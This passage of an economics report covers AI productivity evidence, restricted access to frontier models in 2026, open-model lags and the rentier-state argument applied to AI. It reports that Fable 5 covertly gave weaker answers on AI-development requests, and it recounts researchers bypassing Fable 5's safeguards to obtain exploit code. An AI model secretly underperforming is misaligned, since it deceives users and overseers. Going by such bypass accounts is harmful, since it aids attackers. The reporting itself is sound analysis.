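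Revenue gains were largest among the top 10 percent of firms, so a typical start-up gained much less than the average suggests. The start-ups needed no more workers than the comparison group and wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment. Their customers and owners may have benefited, but little of the gain went into new jobs.

A 2025 study by Pereira López and colleagues, cited by the World Bank, found that a Czech programme of training, contact with other firms and practice with AI tools raised AI adoption by 26 percent and helped firms grow. In both cases the firms already had something to build on. Firms in poorer countries may gain less from similar help, or they may gain more because nobody has shown them these uses before.

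### What firms report

Surveys of ordinary firms show much smaller gains. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in three of the countries, and a university ran the one in Australia. The executives were unpaid, and their past forecasts of their own firms' sales had been fairly accurate.

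| | United States | Britain | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity over the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Average effect on jobs over the past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected effect on productivity over the next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% |

Across all four countries, executives thought AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over the previous three years. Since 89 percent reported no effect, the rest must have reported an average gain of about 2.6 percent. These figures are rough, because executives chose between ranges and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain below 5 percent as 2.5 percent. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by another 1.4 percent over the next three years and to cut jobs by 0.7 percent.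 British firms that expected cuts said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives at about the same time. The executives estimated that AI had raised their workers' productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. But the changes in revenue and staff that they attributed to AI implied a productivity gain of only about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4 percent elsewhere. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, whom the World Bank cites, found a larger effect of 4 percent among 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024.

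Official surveys find far fewer firms using AI. The US Census Bureau put the share at 18 percent in December 2025, up from 5 percent in February 2024, and firms expected it to reach 21 percent within six months. The estimates vary this much because surveys differ in whom they ask and what they count as AI. A firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot may count as a user in one survey and not in another.

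The World Bank's own 2026 survey asked what firms used AI for. It covered more than 4,200 firms with at least five workers.

| Firms using | United States | Average of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| A chatbot, firms with 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| A chatbot, firms with 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| AI agents or automated workflows, all firms | 24% | 10% |

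Small firms in Kenya and Nigeria use AI about as much as small American firms. Even among Nigerian firms that keep mainly handwritten records, 21 percent use some form of AI. The countries differ more in how many larger firms use AI and how many firms use it to run whole processes. Well-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI.

But the survey leaves out the smallest businesses. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half of workers are self-employed.

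### Why task gains and flat firm results can both be real

Alex Imas and his co-author call this contrast between controlled studies and aggregate statistics a "disconnect" in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026). Much of it comes from how little people use AI at work. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used it for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI cut the time for every such task by 40 percent, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the work done in those 1.8 hours would have taken 3 hours without it. The saving would be 1.2 hours, or 3 percent of a 40-hour week. If employees spent half of the saved time on extra work, output would rise by 1.5 percent, which few managers could distinguish from the growth of an ordinary good year.

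The time saved may also come in pieces too small to use. If someone spends three hours a week on email, a 12 percent saving is about 22 minutes, spread over five days. To turn such savings into output, a firm usually has to change who does what, and the change costs money before it brings a return. American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI tended to lose productivity at first, and those that got through the dip tended to grow faster later. The results for start-ups suggest that finding the right changes is a large part of the difficulty.

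Many firms also lack what they need to make such changes. Among firms that had not invested in AI, 36 percent told Baslandze and colleagues that their staff were not trained to use it, and 42 percent thought the technology was too immature.

Customers may receive part of the gain instead. Suppose an agency translates 100 reports a month at $1,000 each. With AI, the same staff translate 115, but rivals use AI too, and competition pushes the price down to $870. The agency still takes in about $100,000 a month, so its sales per worker are unchanged, but its clients get 15 more reports for the same money. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales per worker, which should exclude price changes, but busy executives may well have answered from revenue figures.

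Baslandze and colleagues think some gains hadn't yet reached revenue when firms were surveyed, and that revenue doesn't capture some improvements in quality. Surveys of existing firms also leave out new ones. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT appeared, areas with more AI gained about eight more small firms a quarter than they otherwise would have, while fewer large firms started there. Many of the new businesses may stay small. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI led many people to start businesses alone, without a matching rise in ventures likely to grow.

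If competition is passing the gains on, customers are benefiting even though firms' results are flat. If firms lack the skills or haven't reorganised, there is not much gain to pass on yet. Prices could help tell the two apart. If customers are already benefiting, translation and bookkeeping should be getting cheaper compared with services that AI can't do, such as plumbing.

### Competitors, wages and unreleased models

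An experiment that compares people who have AI with people who don't can mislead when the two groups compete. Suppose two dressmakers on the same street each sell 100 dresses a month. One gets an AI assistant and sells 110, but the ten extra sales all come from the other, who now sells 90. The experiment would measure a 22 percent gain from AI, although the street sells as many dresses as before. It can also understate the gain if the dressmaker without AI copies her rival's new ideas.

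A trial inside one company also cannot show what happens to wages or jobs when every company adopts the tool. If support agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs 13 percent fewer agents. Novices gained most in the experiment, but they may also be the people the company stops hiring. In the Philippines, where about 1.3 million people work in outsourced services, reduced hiring could matter more than the gain in productivity, which goes largely to foreign companies and their customers. The World Bank reports that in South Asia, generative AI has already cut monthly job advertisements by about 20 percent in the office occupations it can most easily replace.

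Independent researchers can also test only the models they can access. The Sierra Leonean chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo during the study and the Kenyan assistant on GPT-4, and newer models had replaced both by the time the results appeared. When a company keeps its strongest model for its own staff or a few chosen customers, it can run its own trials, but outsiders can't measure how much everyone else loses by not having it.

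## Who gets the strongest models, and how their capabilities reach others

Until 2026, AI companies sold their best models to almost anyone who could pay. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all kept some of the strongest models from most customers for weeks or months. Meanwhile other developers, most of them Chinese, kept publishing models only a few months behind. A country with no frontier company can therefore gain from a model by buying it or by waiting for someone to match it. Limiting sales can also lengthen the wait, because a model is easier to copy when it is on general sale.

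### Mythos and its first customers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test their own products with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

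Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its most capable model for coding in general and attributes its skill at finding security flaws to that broader ability. By keeping the model from attackers, Anthropic also kept it from people who would have used it for ordinary programming.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, France and Japan, once they met its security requirements. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the original list included no foreign firms or governments, and American officials then objected when Anthropic wanted to add some, citing security and a shortage of computing power. If so, American firms had a head start of at least eight weeks. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands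 of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools, so even the longer list covered very few of them.

### The export order of June 2026

Later accounts of the next four weeks differ on some details. The dates below come from the companies' own statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general sale and gives Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
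| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

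The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that the company's chief executive had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

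Anthropic called the problem minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, and a British government tester had announced on 9 June that his team broke through Fable 5's safeguards within hours. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order did little to stop foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi. It did affect legitimate users. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

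To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The public got Fable 5 back, but it is slightly less useful because the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model.

### Limits that companies set themselves

OpenAI limited its new models to a small group at the government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The group had about 20 partners, each approved by name by the government, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal process because it keeps the best tools from users, foreign partners and the people who defend networks. The government later removed the restriction.

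The preview covered the whole GPT-5.6 series, not only Sol, the strongest model. Terra, another model in the series, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and cost half as much. So for most customers, the limit also delayed a price cut on capabilities they could already buy.

A company's own staff always have a model first. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and OpenAI spent several weeks testing Sol. Some systems may stay internal for much longer. The research group Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced in May 2026, as unreleased. Outsiders rarely know what models a company is using internally, so comparisons between released models probably understate how far ahead the leading companies' researchers are.

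Companies can also sell a model while holding back some of its abilities. According to its documentation, Fable 5 would recognise requests for help with developing frontier language models and give less effective answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the outcry over what critics called "secret sabotage", after which Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) points out that the company did not drop the limits. Because they protect Anthropic's position in its own market, they are harder to defend as a safety measure than limits on hacking.

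Leicht expects companies and officials to favour trusted American buyers because of misuse, copying and a shortage of computing power. There is some evidence of the shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, then had to pay extra. If companies ration by price, customers in poor countries will drop out first. A government that wants its own firms served first can ration by nationality.

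### How far behind the open models are

The June order would not have affected a firm that ran an open-weight model on its own computers, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. How much that protects a country depends on how good the open models are.

Researchers usually measure how many months open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index of AI ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that a closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier.

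Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American centre CAISI, ran separate evaluations of the same model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of 70 short hacking tasks and a test on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. The model's lag behind the frontier ranged from just over three months to almost seven, depending on the test.

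| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent general estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Across many models, the lag was four months in May 2026, up from about three the previous October. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag on hacking alone at six to seven months. AISI had found four to seven, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These estimates come from different tests, so they do not show a clear trend. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure hides which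 abilities the open models have matched.

The measure also gives only the age of the ability that open models now have, not how long people will wait for open models to match today's best. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could know when an open model would reach that score. AISI similarly notes that the short lag behind earlier models does not mean open models will be as quick to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. Anthropic itself expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

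### Whether Chinese developers still publish

The recent record suggests that Chinese firms are becoming more careful about what they publish, rather than giving up on open models, as Leicht wrote they seemed to be doing. In August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). By mid-October Epoch AI ranked it the top open-weight model on hacking. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. People's Daily is a state newspaper praising Chinese companies, but the release is easy to check.

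On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, whose cheap open model startled investors in January 2025, set out rules for future releases. It restated its commitment to open weights. But approval to offer a model online will no longer count as approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each new model with others on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

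DeepSeek can release a model under standard procedures if it is weaker than the best existing open model in these areas. A model that matches or beats the best open one needs approval from the company's ethics committee, after tests without the filters that protect the online service. If a model matches the leading closed systems in any area, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if an analysis shows that the model is below the company's red lines by a safety margin.

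The strictest rule therefore takes effect when an open model would catch up with the frontier in a dangerous area. If DeepSeek applies it firmly, policy will cause some lag in those areas, even if DeepSeek's engineers could close it. But the rule for weaker models loosens whenever a rival publishes something stronger, so the least careful developer partly sets the standard. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and that the committee's members come from its own staff.

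Beijing could also restrict open-weight models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

### How know-how leaves the companies

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to see inside the stronger model. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $30,000 at Sol's output price, far less than developing a frontier model. The answers don't reveal how the leading company trained its model, and the developer still needs a capable model to start from. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source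 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond, and nobody has publicly shown that it happened.

Followers use much less computing to train their models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch AI's general index (148 and 150). General progress in training methods over that period would explain a reduction of less than half. The rest may come from distillation, published research, or staff who change employers, as Bell's engineers did. Part of the gap may also be error, since Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

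A company that wants to stop distillation can watch for suspicious customers or sell to fewer people, but selling to fewer people also reduces legitimate use of its model. Engineers could learn from Bell's patents by reading them, but a rival learns from a closed AI model mostly by using it.

### What happens to the price

The Mythos episode illustrates the falling prices that Korinek and McKelvey measured. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens in April. In June OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on one hacking benchmark while using about a third as many tokens, and priced Sol at $30 per million. At those rates, a job that used $125 of output from Mythos Preview would have cost about $10 with Sol less than 12 weeks later. The comparison relies on OpenAI's own test of one kind of work, and at first only about 20 partners could buy Sol.

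Open models are cheaper still. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. It also cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money.

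Competition from open models lowers the prices AI companies can charge, even to customers who never use an open model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates the effect of the gap between the frontier and the best open model narrowing by about half. In its model, the closed companies' share of the market falls from 81 to 61 percent, and buyers gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 percent of those companies' annual revenue, depending on the method. The accounting firm in Accra is therefore unlikely to lose most of its savings to a higher price, as long as someone keeps publishing open models good enough for accounting.

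### When a few months matter

For much ordinary work, a model has to reach a certain standard, and exceeding it adds little. If the best model saves the firm in Accra $4,000 a year and one four months older saves it $3,800, the firm loses $200 a year by using the older model but may well save more than that on the price.

Physicists at the CMS experiment compared open models with GPT models when they built an assistant to answer staff questions, described in *Archi* (2026). The best open model scored about as well as GPT-5.3, then four months old, and somewhat below the newer GPT-5.5. A panel of people still judged its answers correct and useful on average, and the open model was cheaper and kept the data private. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say they think the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, and that the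 DeepSeek model that caused a stir in 2025 could not.

Leicht argues that no fixed level of capability is good enough in contests between AI systems. Suppose an attacker's model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software and the bank's own model finds 90 of them first, leaving ten open. If both models become twice as good, the attacker's finds 200 and the bank's finds 180, so the bank has 20 open flaws even though its model has improved. Similarly, a trading firm with the second-best model may lose money to the firm with the best one, however good both are. The world as a whole loses little from a lag in trading, because one firm's loss is mostly another's gain, but a country whose firms are always behind would still lose income to other countries.

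AISI describes the months before open models catch up with the best closed ones as preparation time for cyber defenders who have access to the closed models. A Ghanaian bank that is not on Anthropic's list doesn't get that time, and may then face attackers using open models that are just as good.

Older models can be good enough for attackers too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had finished the fix, but delivering it took time, and access to a stronger model would not have solved that.

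A lag matters most if models speed up their makers' own research. According to Epoch AI, open models trail the best models by four months, or 8 points on its index, which implies that the best models gain about 2 points a month. If they doubled that pace by speeding up research, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 16 points. The lag could also lengthen, because the leading companies would be working with models that nobody else had. Anthropic limits Fable 5's help with AI development, so at least one company considers such help worth withholding.

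The general lag has grown by only about a month since 2025, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* reports no sign that closed models are pulling away. The leaders also sometimes slow down. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI has paused some internal training for safety reasons. Anthropic's two-month delay is half the general lag. Followers could use the time to catch up, although those that depend on distillation would have less new output to copy.

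### Brief exceptions or the start of tiered access

The restrictions on general-purpose models were brief. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 only as a step towards wider release. Both developers lose revenue when they can't sell their best models, and their customers can turn to Chinese ones.

Restrictions on hacking ability have lasted much longer. Anthropic has limited the Mythos models to approved organisations since April. According to an unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, only American organisations could get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, in September. If that is correct, foreign organisations had less access to Mythos 5.1 than they had been promised for Mythos Preview in June.

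Review by the US government before release is also becoming routine. An executive order of 2 June created a framework for it, and Leicht says the order lets the government use frontier models for up to 30 days before the public does. Anthropic has since promised officials early access to any model that clearly advances abilities relevant to national security. Access now goes roughly first to company staff and the US government, then to approved, mostly American organisations, then to paying customers, who get models with safeguards, and finally to everyone else through open models.

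For accounting, translation and most other office work, the last two groups are at most a few months behind, and the delay does them little harm. The order would matter much more if the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives grew. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call this gap the "frontier premium". They expect that if progress is fast and the premium large, the United States will have both the means and the motive to restrict the best systems far more tightly. With today's small premium, a ban on a general-purpose model mostly sends its customers to a competitor.

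## What enclave revenue does to political power

In June 2026 the American government decided which foreigners could use an American company's models. Revenue from an enclave can also change how a government treats its own citizens. A government that gets most of its money from a sector with few workers has less reason to bargain with the rest of its citizens or to pay for their schools and hospitals. Political scientists developed this argument by studying oil states, and writers on AI have recently adopted it.

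### The rentier state

According to Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Mahdavy defined it as a state that receives large rents from abroad, for example by selling oil for far more than it costs to pump. Hazem Beblawi later added that the rents must go straight to the government and that only a few people help to produce them. Many mining countries fit this description. Cocoa exporters usually don't, because crops earn little rent, the money goes to private sellers first, and growing them takes many workers.

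Ross collected several explanations of why such a state might stay undemocratic. One is that a government with oil money can leave its people almost untaxed, so they may have less reason to demand representation. Historians trace that demand in early modern England and France to kings' attempts to raise taxes. After Kuwait and Qatar discovered oil, their rulers became less accountable to the merchants. A government can also spend oil money on winning support, which helped Mexico's ruling party stay in power in the 1970s, or on suppressing dissent. The Republic of Congo used its oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. The source of growth may also matter, because growth usually moves people into schools and skilled jobs, where they learn to organise and become hard to replace, but oil can make a country rich without that.

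Not all specialists on the Middle East accept the argument about tax. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand an account of how the government spent them. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

### Testing the claim

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, scoring each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). Countries that exported more fuel relative to GDP had lower scores five years later than their income, earlier score and some other traits would predict. A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not.

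The harm was greater in poor countries. In Ross's hypothetical country of 20 million people, a new oil field that exports $10 billion a year lowers the score by 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000.

Ross had less success explaining why. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Allowing for government consumption shrank it by 7 percent, and for military spending by 6 percent. Even added together, these reductions leave more than two-thirds of the effect unexplained.

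A more serious problem is that much of the world's oil lies under countries that were undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. When Ross controlled for whatever was special about the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil fell by 60 percent but was still detectable. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote. Almost every other factor he measured also lost significance, so 27 years of data may have been too few for that method.

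Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data from 1800 to 2006 to plot resource income against democracy scores in 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Resource income seemed to harm democracy in 8 of them and help it in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no general harm to democracy in statistical tests that covered up to 163 countries.

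Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's own data and agreed with them about the years before the 1970s. But few countries produced much oil then. In 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006. The table shows how often countries became democratic.

| Chance of becoming democratic in a given year | Countries with little or no oil | Countries with oil income above $100 a person |
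|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without much oil had about a 53 percent chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, compared with about 27 percent for one with oil.

Andersen and Ross think nationalisation allowed oil revenue to help dictators stay in power. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments raised their share of the profits from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. That would have given dictators the money to resist the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove this without better data on nationalisation.

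### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Suppose two dictatorships both score 20 out of 100 for democracy in 1975. By 2005 the one with oil has risen to 30 and the other to 70. Someone who follows only the oil state sees democracy improve while oil money flows in, and concludes that oil did no harm. Someone who compares the two countries in 2005 may blame oil for the whole 40-point gap, although the countries probably differ in other ways too.

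Andersen and Ross accuse Haber and Menaldo of the first mistake. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but much more slowly than other countries. The criticism applies only to the country-by-country histories that make up about half of Haber and Menaldo's study. The other half compares oil states with other countries, and the dispute there is mainly about whether the effect of oil changed around 1980.

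The estimated effect depends heavily on the date of that change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change happened in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it happened in 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in scores, even within oil-rich dictatorships.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure oil wealth. In 2001 Ross used oil exports as a share of GDP, which makes poor countries look richer in oil than they are. Oil exports of $1,000 per person equal half of GDP in a country with an income of $2,000 per person, but 2 percent where income is $50,000. Andersen and Ross prefer oil income per person.

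An average over all countries can also hide differences between them. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, studied changes in the world price of each country's main export, using data on 131 countries between 1962 and 2009. Few countries can influence that price, so if their politics changes after a price rise, the extra revenue is a likely cause. On average, price rises had no reliable effect. But when Caselli and Tesei grouped countries by the kind of government they had before prices rose, they found that autocracies became more autocratic while democracies did not change.

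The effect was strongest in moderate autocracies. When the price of the main export rises by 20 percent a year for three years, the average autocracy's score on a scale from −10 to 10 falls by about 0.08 points in a year. The score falls by about 0.22 points in an autocracy 5 points milder than average and hardly moves in one 3 points harsher. These numbers are tiny because most governments change nothing in a typical year and a few change a lot. The price of oil doubled in the three years before Kazakhstan's government tightened the rules on political parties in 2002. A year later the number of legal parties had dropped from 19 to 8.

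Caselli and Tesei explain the pattern with a model in which rulers choose how much to spend on keeping power. More revenue gives rulers more money to spend and more reason to keep power. Because extra spending has diminishing returns, a ruler who already represses heavily responds little to a windfall. Caselli and Tesei tentatively suggest that countries like Norway stay democratic because repression would not work well there, or because holding office brings fewer private rewards.

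Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and its fuel exports in 1995 were 13 percent of GDP, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Botswana is harder for the theory to explain. It depended more on exports of non-fuel minerals than any other country on Ross's list, at 35 percent of GDP, yet it has held competitive elections since independence. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg 2011) names both countries as successes among resource-rich economies.

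Coffee booms have coincided with electoral fraud and violence, although by Ross's reasoning a crop should be harmless because the money goes to private growers. In the three years before El Salvador's 1977 election, coffee prices rose by an average of 41 percent a year. The ruling party won by fraud, and government forces attacked a protest rally, killing as many as fifty people. The same thing happened a year later in Guatemala, where an alliance of coffee growers and the army held power. So who owns the revenue may matter more than which product it comes from.

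Later studies reach different conclusions about oil's effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy. In a review of hundreds of studies, Ross (2015) concludes that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no consensus that a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The best-supported claim is that oil money helps dictators stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

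### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the argument to AI that can do most work better and more cheaply than people. They argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because, since the industrial revolution, countries have needed educated and healthy workers to become rich and strong, so even a ruler who cared nothing for children had a reason to build schools.

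If AI does the work, a dollar spent on chips and power stations earns more than a dollar spent on teaching. Companies replace their staff, wages fall, and the government comes to rely on revenue from AI. Workers then have nothing to withhold that the government or the companies need, so they receive only what the people in charge choose to give them. Tadepalli illustrates this with a fifteenth-century autocrat who couldn't oppress his peasants too harshly because he needed them to farm the fields. If a time traveller gave him farms that ran themselves, he might be more willing to throw the peasants in jail.

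The argument is about bargaining power rather than income. Suppose a government raises $240 billion a year, including $180 billion from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. A month-long general strike costs it about $15 billion and closes the ports and hospitals. Later, AI companies pay $180 billion of the total and workers pay only $60 billion. The same strike then costs the government $5 billion, and the ports stay open because machines run them.

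People could lose power in this way while becoming richer. In one of the earlier examples, everyone outside the AI sector earned more, although their share of national income fell from 90 to 47 percent. Still, a government that gave up on people who earn 47 percent of all income would lose a lot of tax revenue. The full intelligence curse requires AI to replace nearly everyone, and how soon it could do so is uncertain. In *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), a Future of Life Institute interview, Drago says one barrier to this is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down.

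### What carries over from oil to AI

AI companies resemble oil producers in several ways. They employ few people for their size, and they could earn large rents if competitors fall behind. Their data centres can't be moved, use enormous amounts of electricity and are easy for governments to find. But the taxation part of the rentier argument describes only a possible future, because no government depends on AI revenue yet. Even in the United States, the AI sector produces less than 1 percent of the country's output, and its companies can put off much of their tax.

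AI profits also go to private companies first, as oil profits did before the 1970s. According to Andersen and Ross, oil did little to prevent democracy in that period. This is only partly reassuring, because democracy scores measure how governments treat their citizens and may miss the influence of companies. United Fruit lobbied Washington against Guatemala's land reform before the American-backed coup of 1954, though historians disagree about how much the company mattered. AI companies can seek favourable laws at home by spending their profits on lobbying and election campaigns.

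A government that takes a large share of AI profits, through taxes or by owning the companies, can pay for pensions and schools. But it also gains the kind of income that helped dictators after 1974. Judging from the oil states, the danger is greatest where courts and the opposition are already weak.

AI differs most from oil in its effect on work. Oil didn't replace Norway's nurses or builders. Most adults there went on working and paying income tax, so the state still needed them. Norway shows that a democracy can survive large rents, but not what happens when the economy no longer needs most of its workers. No oil state has been through that, but the Gulf monarchies have come closer. They have long relied on foreign workers for much of their labour while supporting their own citizens with oil money.

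AI could also make repression easier. Oil money can buy weapons and pay soldiers, but soldiers can refuse to shoot. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military in the 1970s, yet the monarchy fell in February 1979 after the army declared itself neutral. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces than other countries, but found no evidence that a larger share of their people served in them. Software that reads messages or recognises faces needs far fewer people to run it, so fewer people could refuse. Police in China already use facial recognition to identify protesters.

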